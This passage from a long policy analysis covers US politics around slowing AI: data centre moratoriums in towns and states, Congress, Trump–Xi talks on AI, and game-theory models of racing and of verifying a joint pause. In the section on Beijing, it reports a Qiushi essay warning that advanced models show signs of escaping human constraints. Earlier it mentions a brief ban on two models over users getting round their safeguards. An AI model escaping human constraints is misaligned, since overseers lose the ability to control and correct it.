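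The new Congress will change who holds the first of these positions. Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide what comes to a vote. Jeffries, who pointed to Trahan's work in September as an example of what his party was doing on AI, is the obvious candidate for Speaker. Cantwell is in line to lead the Senate committee on which she is now the senior Democrat. Hearings will be easier to arrange, and Johnson, who thinks a moratorium would help China, will no longer be able to keep one off the House floor.

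The handover will also force sponsors to reintroduce their proposals, because every bill that has not passed dies when the old Congress ends on 3 January. This matters little for the SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors have yet to introduce formally. Trahan could use the occasion to bring Obernolte back, though he might insist that she restore the provision overriding state laws, which she removed.

Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and the Republicans who have shown interest, such as Hawley and Kennedy, have backed testing and kill switches, not limits on the speed of development. Until Trump leaves office in January 2029, any law that slows AI development will need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. He could also act without Congress. The Super Intelligence Force set its deadline for auditors in less time than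 most bills wait for committee action, and its members answer to Trump, who has already changed course once.

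## Data centre moratoriums in towns and states

By December 2026 Congress had passed no law to slow AI development, but hundreds of American towns and counties had voted to stop data centre construction. Data centres are buildings full of computers. AI companies use the largest ones to train and run their systems, while other data centres store files or run websites. A company can keep developing more capable systems in the data centres it already has, so a moratorium on new ones does not halt frontier AI development. But these moratoriums are legally binding on companies, unlike any federal measure to slow AI.

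### How many places acted

Nobody keeps an official count of data centre moratoriums, and unofficial counts measure different things. In August 2026 the National League of Cities, an association of local governments, published a tracker listing 76 localities that had tried to adopt a moratorium or a permanent ban. According to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026), most had succeeded, and proposals had failed in three places.

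That list was far from complete. GatherGov, which searches the meeting records of more than 9,000 cities and counties, found that between January and August 632 of them had taken concrete steps towards a pause, although some had only introduced a proposal or ordered a staff study. By 7 October nearly 500 communities had adopted a moratorium or a ban, according to KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026).

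Active local moratoriums rose from 55 in April to 183 in August, according to the tracker used in *Fear of AI Bubble Could Pop the Bubble*, from the investment newsletter Interconnected. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reported in June that localities had adopted more than 300 bans and moratoriums since 2023, the vast majority of them in 2026. Most local bans and moratoriums therefore came before the Hugging Face incident in July and the company heads' calls for a slowdown in September.

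### A Texas county backs down

In May 2026, Hill County, outside Dallas, adopted the first data centre moratorium in Texas, stopping new data centre and energy storage projects for a year. Several developers had approached the county within a few weeks. The elected commissioners acted after hours of hostile testimony from residents, and one commissioner, Jim Holcomb, said people feared for the water supply and their quality of life, according to Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026).

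The moratorium lasted a month. The commissioners rescinded it after a developer sued for $100 million in damages, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. A small county facing a lawsuit of that size has a reason to give in even if it might win. The county may not have had the power to adopt the moratorium. In February a Republican state senator had warned officials in Hood County, also in Texas, that they had no legal authority to impose one, and they voted down two attempts.

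Local governments elsewhere have more power over land use, but developers still challenge them. In California, the developer of what would be the state's largest data centre is suing Imperial County over an emergency moratorium. According to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, the company argues that the county must show a "current and immediate threat" to health or safety, and that public opposition alone does not qualify.

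Some moratoriums have led to stricter rules. On 10 November the commissioners of Boulder County, Colorado, ended theirs by voting unanimously to limit data centres to 50 kilowatts (VandenEinde 2026, *Boulder County Commissioners ban large-scale data centers*). That is about the average electricity use of 40 American homes, so the limit effectively bans the data centres that AI companies want.

### New York pauses permits

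On 4 June 2026, in the last hours of its session, the New York legislature passed a one-year moratorium on certain permits for large data centres. The Senate voted 44–16 and the Assembly 102–39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.

Governor Kathy Hochul imposed her own pause before the bill had become law. Executive Order 62, signed on 14 July, stopped the state's environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits to any data centre able to use 50 megawatts or more, a thousand times Boulder County's limit. The order exempts data centres that mainly serve purposes such as manufacturing, medical care or education. It runs until the state finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expected the study to take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed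 Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline.

The pause affects a lot of planned capacity. In May, requests to connect data centres to New York's grid totalled nearly 12 gigawatts, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*. Many of the data centres in such requests are never built, so the figure overstates how much the pause will stop.

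Other states have tried similar measures. The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* covers Maine, and *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) covers Oregon and the September freeze in Texas.

| State | What the measure covered | Who acted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | Large data centres, until November 2027 | Legislature | Governor vetoed it |
| New York | Environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more | Governor, after the legislature passed its own bill | In force until the state completes its study |
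| Texas | Grid approvals from 3 August, and environmental permits from 21 September | Governor and state agencies | Still in force on 1 November |
| Oregon | Use of state land, then air and water permits from 9 October | State government | Due to last until 1 July 2027 |

The pauses in New York and Texas took effect quickly because each governor already oversaw agencies whose approval developers needed. A governor can lift such a pause as easily as impose it.

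### Why this issue reached a decision

The harms of a data centre are much easier to see than the risks of superintelligence. Residents worry about their electricity bills, their water, and the noise and emissions from a particular site. Jamie Jeffery, the mayor of Lochbuie, Colorado, gave water as the reason for the town's five-year moratorium in *My town passed a data center moratorium. Yours can, too* (2026). The harms fall on the people near the building, while most of the benefits go to users and investors elsewhere. With climate legislation, by contrast, the costs of the limits themselves fell hardest on particular states.

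Opponents of data centres also had a workable proposal. A council can copy a moratorium from another town, and an inspector can see whether a large building is going up. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, describes the options in its guide *Bans and Moratoriums*. Supporters of a halt on frontier AI have no equivalent permit to withhold or building site to inspect. Town councils gave critics who were making no progress in Washington an alternative venue, as licensing hearings and courts had done for opponents of nuclear power.

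Politicians could see that voters cared about data centres. Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* reports that residents sent Seattle's council more than 98,000 emails before it voted unanimously in June to stop large new data centres. In Festus, Missouri, several council members lost their seats after approving a data centre. Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026) cites a count of local ballot measures on data centres by Ballotpedia, an elections website. Voters had decided 47 of the 2026 measures by 4 November, and favoured tighter controls in 46. Campaigners tend to force a vote where they expect to win, so this result doesn't represent the whole country, but it is better evidence of voters' priorities than a poll that asks whether people are worried about AI.

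Opposition to data centres crosses party lines. Barkin and colleagues looked at ten states that were electing governors and had much of the country's planned capacity. Nine of the 20 nominees wanted a pause on new construction, and the other 11 wanted conditions on it. Each group was split about evenly between the parties.

Texas politicians competed to sound tougher on data centres, as British parties once did on climate. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican seeking re-election, had promoted the state as a home for data centres. On 3 August he stopped new ones from connecting to the grid until regulators had audited their requests. The grid operator was considering about 474 GW of connection requests, around 90% of it from data centres, and the total was more than five times the state's record demand, according to the Washington Examiner's *Abbott’s data center moratorium stirs mixed reactions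 in Texas*. The state's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, called the order "all hat and no cattle", and Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said it was too little, too late, according to TechSpot. The order exempted projects that generated their own power, but the September freeze on environmental permits affected many of those too.

Many places also gave up little by adopting a moratorium. Boise, Idaho, approved one on "mega data centers" on 10 November with no applications pending. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) finds that state and local governments increasingly act before anyone proposes a project. Many countries likewise banned heritable genome editing before anyone could do it. Support was weaker where the choice was harder. Memphis already had data centre projects, and its council split 6–6 on an 18-month moratorium before approving a 135-day one by 7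 votes to 5.

### A national moratorium stalls

In late March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill for a federal moratorium on AI data centres, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026). Sanders released his bill to ban superintelligence six months later. The moratorium bill has not become law.

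The local backlash may not help a national bill much. President Trump said he "would absolutely want" a big data centre if he were a mayor or governor who was offered one. Some people also tolerate local moratoriums because they are local. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that communities are best placed to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a data centre. A legislator who agrees could defend a county's right to refuse one and still vote against a federal ban.

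### Do moratoriums limit computing power?

Frontier AI needs enormous amounts of computing power, so blocking enough data centres would eventually slow its development. Some opponents of the moratoriums expect this to happen. The Washington Examiner opinion article *We've seen the data center hysterics before* warns that stopping construction "will bring the AI boom to a halt".

So far the moratoriums have stopped very little. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data centre capacity, checked projects one by one. In October it estimated that local moratoriums covered areas with about 21 GW of planned capacity but would probably delay only three projects, totalling about 2.3 GW. It expected 38 GW to open in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The moratorium estimate left out the freeze on environmental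 permits in Texas. The developers of most of the other projects already had legal protection or would not need the blocked permits until the moratoriums had expired. Charlotte, North Carolina, for example, exempted existing projects from its 150-day moratorium.

Reports of widespread delays and cancellations can make local opposition look more powerful than it is. More than a quarter of the 110 data centre projects due to open in 2025 were late, but Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that the research firm Sightline knew of only nine cancellations. Most moratoriums came after those delays, so they cannot have caused them. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) rejected the claim, made by several news outlets in the spring, that half of the American capacity due in 2026 would be late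 or cancelled. It traced the figure to an article about electrical parts from China, not about local opposition.

There is less evidence on whether blocked projects move elsewhere. Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, found that most bans were in metropolitan areas, while two-thirds of new facilities were heading for rural ones. This could be because developers go where they are welcome, but they also want cheap land and power, so many would have chosen rural sites anyway. Iceotope argues that the investment relocates, but it sells cooling equipment to data centres and so has a commercial interest in the question. Still, a developer refused by one county has thousands of others to try, and only a state or federal pause would close off many of them at once.

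State pauses could matter much more after 2027, because about three-quarters of the capacity due that year in the 20 leading states was already under construction by November. Most of the 62.2 GW that Barkin and colleagues expect the United States to add in 2028 is not yet under construction, and almost 30% of it is in Texas. The Texas grid operator aims to finish its audit by 10 December, but the state's permit freeze will continue until the state decides to issue permits again. If Texas waits for new legislation, the freeze could last close to a year.

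Even a shortage of data centres might not slow frontier AI much. Suppose a company expects to have 100 units of computing power and plans to use 20 to train its next model. If moratoriums reduce its total to 90, it can still use 20 for the model and cut back elsewhere, perhaps by limiting free use of its chatbot. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) also suggests that the shortage could shift from data centres to chips, and a company short of chips can put the ones it has in whichever data centre is ready.

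### A coalition with other aims

The campaign against data centres may help supporters of an AI halt more through its organisation than through its effect on computing power. It has local groups across the country, experience of winning votes, and members from both parties, which is roughly what Skocpol thought American climate campaigners lacked. Some of those groups might back limits on AI itself if asked.

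But most of their members joined for other reasons, and developers can meet many of their demands without building any less. A company can pay for grid upgrades, use less water or offer credits on household bills. In St. Louis, a developer agreed to about $15 million in community benefits. A data centre that meets every local condition can still be used to train a more capable AI system. WilmerHale notes that many localities let their moratoriums lapse once they have written permanent rules, as Cambridge did after its pause on genetic research in 1976.

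Not all critics of data centres fear powerful AI. The AI Now Institute describes the industry's boom as "speculative", and someone who expects AI to disappoint has little reason to ban superintelligence. These sceptics can vote against a data centre alongside people who fear powerful AI, but a campaign for a halt would have to persuade many of the data centre's opponents that AI is capable enough to be dangerous.

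## The United States and China: can either halt alone?

Town councils can stop a data centre without thinking about China, but in Washington, China's progress is the main argument against any limit on AI. Mike Johnson used it in September 2026 against a moratorium, and President Trump used it against a much milder slowdown.

### The race as a claim and as a slogan

The argument against the United States halting alone depends on three claims: China would keep developing AI, it would catch up, and losing the lead would put Americans in more danger than carrying on. Each claim needs its own evidence. Someone sure that China would continue may still doubt that it could overtake the United States during a six-month pause. If the race ended in a loss of control over AI, being ahead would not make Americans any safer.

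Trump's slogan, "Whoever wins AI, wins", turns all this into a policy image much like the one that protected nuclear power, since it appeals to national strength and is easy to understand. It can also be defended after almost any change in the facts. Trump says the United States is well ahead and so must not slow down, but if the lead shrank, he could just as easily give that as the reason.

The image also makes people who want limits look foolish or dishonest. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told worried companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, dismissed the risks as overblown.

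Even so, the race has not always decided American policy. According to Garekar, in June 2026 the White House banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around the safeguards on their hacking abilities. It had to use export control law because no law on AI safety existed. The ban was far from a halt, since Anthropic could still develop new models. But officials held back a leading American company while China continued, in a case where the danger was specific and the restriction was short.

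### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump sounded open to cooperation in May 2026. After meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping in Beijing, he said they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* reported that China's foreign ministry had confirmed the two governments would start a dialogue on AI.

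By September neither government wanted to discuss a slowdown. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for one, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman described the American debate as "fear-mongering" (Forlini 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). Sam Altman suggested that a deal on AI safety could win both presidents the Nobel Peace Prize.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September. They agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House's list of results, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They set no limit on development. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what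 each side would tell the other. In mid-November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump then played down even this much cooperation. "We didn't spend that much time talking about it," he told reporters on 26 September, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he "would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot".

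US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent kept working on the dialogue with China. On 10 November he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The dialogue included no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He saw no conflict between this and competition, and said American companies had to keep their lead. The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a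 military agreement, though it quotes Xi as saying that AI must always remain "under human control". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen Trump also opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI.

The two governments had therefore adopted a few measures that slowed neither country's progress, while a joint slowdown never reached the summit's decision agenda. The incident channel could still prove useful. An American president who learned early about a serious accident in a Chinese laboratory, or a Chinese leader who learned of one in an American laboratory, would have a stronger reason to discuss limits than any company head's essay could give them.

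### Two messages from Beijing

Many people in China see American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to stay ahead. Babic, a University of Hong Kong professor quoted by Forlini, called Amodei's essay "self-serving editorializing" that came as the gap between Chinese and American models was shrinking. This suspicion is easy to hold because Amodei wants a speed limit for both countries but also wants the United States to stop selling China advanced chips. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, thinks Xi sees AI as a rare chance to change the technological balance of power.

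Chinese official texts nevertheless show more concern about losing control of AI than the "fear-mongering" remark suggests. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

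On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards would regulate how companies build AI but would not necessarily limit how fast they build it.

An essay and a plan for legislation are weak evidence that China would stop, but they do count against the cruder version of the race argument, in which Chinese leaders see no danger and would never restrain their own companies. The government has acted quickly on a domestic danger before. It made implanting edited embryos a crime about two years after He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies. But no other country stood to gain a strategic advantage from editing babies, as one might from developing frontier AI.

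### What the United Nations can do

António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, asked leaders for guardrails on AI in his final address to the General Assembly on 22 September. According to Al Jazeera, he warned that development "without accountability" could put the world at risk.

The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Both can inform governments but not bind them. The Security Council can adopt binding measures, but the United States and China can each veto them. Xi has asked for shared international rules and technical standards, most recently at a conference in Shanghai in July. Because Trump rejects global regulation, China can support such rules without having to accept any soon.

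If the United States and China reached an agreement first, the United Nations could still help by giving other governments a treaty to join. Without that agreement, it could probably produce only a declaration, as it did on human cloning.

### Why a disaster might not slow the race

The finance scholar David Tan disputes the common assumption that a frightening enough accident would persuade the United States and China to stop racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two competitors racing to deploy artificial general intelligence and finds that the size of a possible catastrophe does not affect their decision to race.

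A simplified version shows why. Let $V$ be the prize for deploying first, $I$ the cost of deploying, $p$ the chance that the system causes a catastrophe, and $D$ the damage each country then suffers, whichever of them caused it. The country that comes second gets no prize. The expected values are:

$$\text{first} = (1-p)V - pD - I, \qquad \text{second} = -pD$$

The difference between them is $(1-p)V - I$. The expected damage, $pD$, appears in both and cancels out.

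Tan concludes that "warning shots", meaning disasters short of extinction, will not slow the race. Tan calls the conditions under which competitors deploy at an expected loss a "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse. For example, suppose the prize for deploying first is 100, the cost is 10, the chance of catastrophe is 20% and the damage would be 500. Going first is then worth 80 − 100 − 10, or −30, and coming second is worth −100. A country that expects its rival to deploy will therefore hurry to deploy first, even at an expected loss. If a serious accident then persuades both governments that a catastrophe would do ten times as much damage, going first is worth −930 and coming second −1,000, so the advantage of going first is still 70.

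Three assumptions produce this result, and each is open to doubt.

In the example, the first country to deploy takes everything. If the second could expect 90 instead of nothing, the advantage of going first would fall from 70 to −2, and nobody would hurry. Tan therefore proposes that competitors agree in advance to share the prize. Tan also proposes making developers liable for the damage, but while a court could impose that liability on companies, it could not easily impose it on a government.

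If the chance of catastrophe is the same whether one country races or both do, a country whose rival is racing can't reduce the risk by staying out, so the expected damage doesn't affect its choice. That changes if a second hurried project adds to the danger, because the country can then make itself safer by staying out.

Each country also assumes that the other will race. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the competitors choose before the race begins and mutual restraint can be stable if the risk outweighs the advantage of going first. The numbers above fit both models. A country that expects its rival to wait compares 0 for waiting with −30 for deploying, and waits. Its decision depends on what it believes the rival will do, so good verification could matter more than a more frightening disaster.

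A warning shot might also work in ways the model leaves out. It could persuade governments that a catastrophe is more likely, not just larger. In the example, neither country would want to go first if the chance of catastrophe rose above 90%. A warning shot could also change domestic politics, because a president whose voters have just lived through an AI disaster has to consider their views as well as the country's strategic position.

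### How long one country could pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long a leading country would keep its lead if it stopped development. In the model, the follower starts six months behind, and about 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader's ideas spreading to it, with the rest coming from its own research. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up, not six.

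In this model, the leader can pause alone for about a year before the follower overtakes it. The diplomacy in the Sanders–Casar bill would therefore have roughly a year to produce a treaty. Better protection of research secrets would extend that period, since halving the rate at which ideas spread would raise the catch-up time to 14.9 months.

The value of such a pause depends on when the danger ends. In the model, if the danger in both countries ends once either one has AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, a one-year pause by the leader, spent on safety research, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A one-year pause by both countries lowers it only slightly more, to 27%. But if the follower's project stays dangerous until it reaches the same level, the leader's pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%. Most of the benefit in the first case therefore depends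 on the assumption that the winner's AI would protect everyone.

### Why a joint pause gets harder to keep

A pause by both countries can last longer because nobody is catching up openly, but a secret project remains a risk. In Gan's model, the time available to respond to such a project shrinks as follows.

1. Both countries stop making their AI more capable, so the gap between them stays the same. They keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months.
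2. A follower that starts cheating later has more computing power to cheat with. It would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two.
3. The leader has to discover the project and restart its own research within that time. As the time shrinks, it needs more intensive monitoring for the same chance of success.
4. Both countries pay for the monitoring. At some point it costs more than they gain from pausing, and they go back to racing.

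To find the date, Gan gives each country a value of 2.5 for a joint pause, 1 for a race and 3.2 for cheating without being caught in time. A cheat who is caught ends up in a race. If $q$ is the chance of getting caught, cheating does not pay when

$$2.5 \ge 3.2(1-q) + 1q$$

which means that $q$ must be at least 32%. If inspectors would find a secret project at an average rate of $m$ times a month, their chance of finding it within $w$ months is $1-e^{-mw}$, and a 32% chance requires $m = 0.383/w$. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at $27m$. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for an $m$ above $1.5/27$, or about 0.056. The two conditions can both hold only if $w$ is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months of the pause.

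The date moves a great deal when the inputs change.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
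| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | The pause cannot start |

The last row matters because a follower that relies on its own research does not slow down as it gets closer. With equal computing power, it would catch up in 4.4 months. If China builds up its own chip supply, an agreement that was possible one year may be impossible a few years later, although cheaper monitoring could partly offset this.

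Gan acknowledges that much of this is illustrative. No evidence guided the values given to each country, and the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still finishes first. A government that cared only about finishing first would therefore have little reason to fear that kind of cheating.

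Not every government would accept a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. That chance is high enough that cheating would leave a country worse off on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. A higher chance would require more monitoring and a shorter agreement.

The threat to resume the race also has to be believable. When Gan replaces the mild risks in the main example with the 80% chance of catastrophe from a race, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than resume the race in response to cheating. The pause can then hold only between about month 6 and month 10, after safety research has made a race less deadly. Gan's and Tan's models differ on how danger affects a race mainly because a second racing country can make a catastrophe more likely in Gan's model but not in Tan's.

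A secret project would get faster during a pause only if computing power kept growing. Governments could agree to stop that growth by limiting new chips or data centres, but this would burden everybody who uses existing AI systems as well as the companies developing new ones.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project has a more detailed proposal, called Plan A, which Gan summarises. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would continue development until 2035, pause when AI matched the top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause:

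- each country would declare its computing power;
- inspectors would count chips and audit data centres;
- companies could train models only in audited data centres;
- research would be open to the other side.

These measures resemble the declarations and inspections of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they give specialists something definite to criticise.

Five years is more than three times as long as such a pause could hold in the main example of Gan's model, though the comparison is rough because that example pauses at a lower level of capability. Gan thinks cheaper monitoring, faster responses and shared safety research would determine whether Plan A could last.

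Counting chips may also miss the cheating that matters most. A country could follow the rules in its declared data centres while training a model in a hidden one, or discover how to do much more with the chips it is allowed. Open research would help inspectors notice such a discovery, but it would also reveal the discovery to the country that was behind.

Gan cites an argument by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who can see what every chip is doing may learn about weapons research or spying. Gan's model counts only the resources spent on monitoring, so it may make agreement look easier than it is.

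An agreement may be easier to reach from 2029, once Trump has left office, but some forecasters expect AI to match the best human researchers before then. If they are right, the United States and China would be negotiating while AI was already speeding up its own development.

### Does the proposal or the political interest come first?

Leaders can start talks without a verifiable proposal. Trump and Xi put AI on their agenda in May 2026 without one, and the negotiators of the chemical weapons ban talked for years before they agreed on inspections. A finished proposal does not create interest either; Plan A has persuaded neither president to consider a pause.

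Trump said in September that he did not want to cooperate because the United States was ahead. His stated reason was not that China would cheat, so even perfect inspections would not remove that objection. A joint pause that kept the American lead might, but China would have less reason to agree to it. The same difficulty arises in Gan's model. If the leader would end up with 55% of control after a race instead of 50%, the follower gains less from a pause, and the last date on which the pause can hold moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

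Verification matters more once leaders are interested in a pause and have to decide on one. Generals and senators would immediately ask a president who wanted a joint pause how anyone would know that China had stopped. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini that the two countries had not yet agreed even on which models to test or how. Without an answer, the president could lose interest or end up with a declaration that nobody can check.

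Political interest probably has to come first for a halt to get onto the governmental agenda, and there has to be a workable way to verify it before it can get much further. Political interest and verification can also develop together. Officials are unlikely to fund research on inspecting data centres unless someone senior wants it, but they could compare ways of testing models, as Bessent proposed in November, without either president endorsing a pause. American and Chinese specialists could start with those comparisons and move on to counting chips if their leaders later asked for it. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
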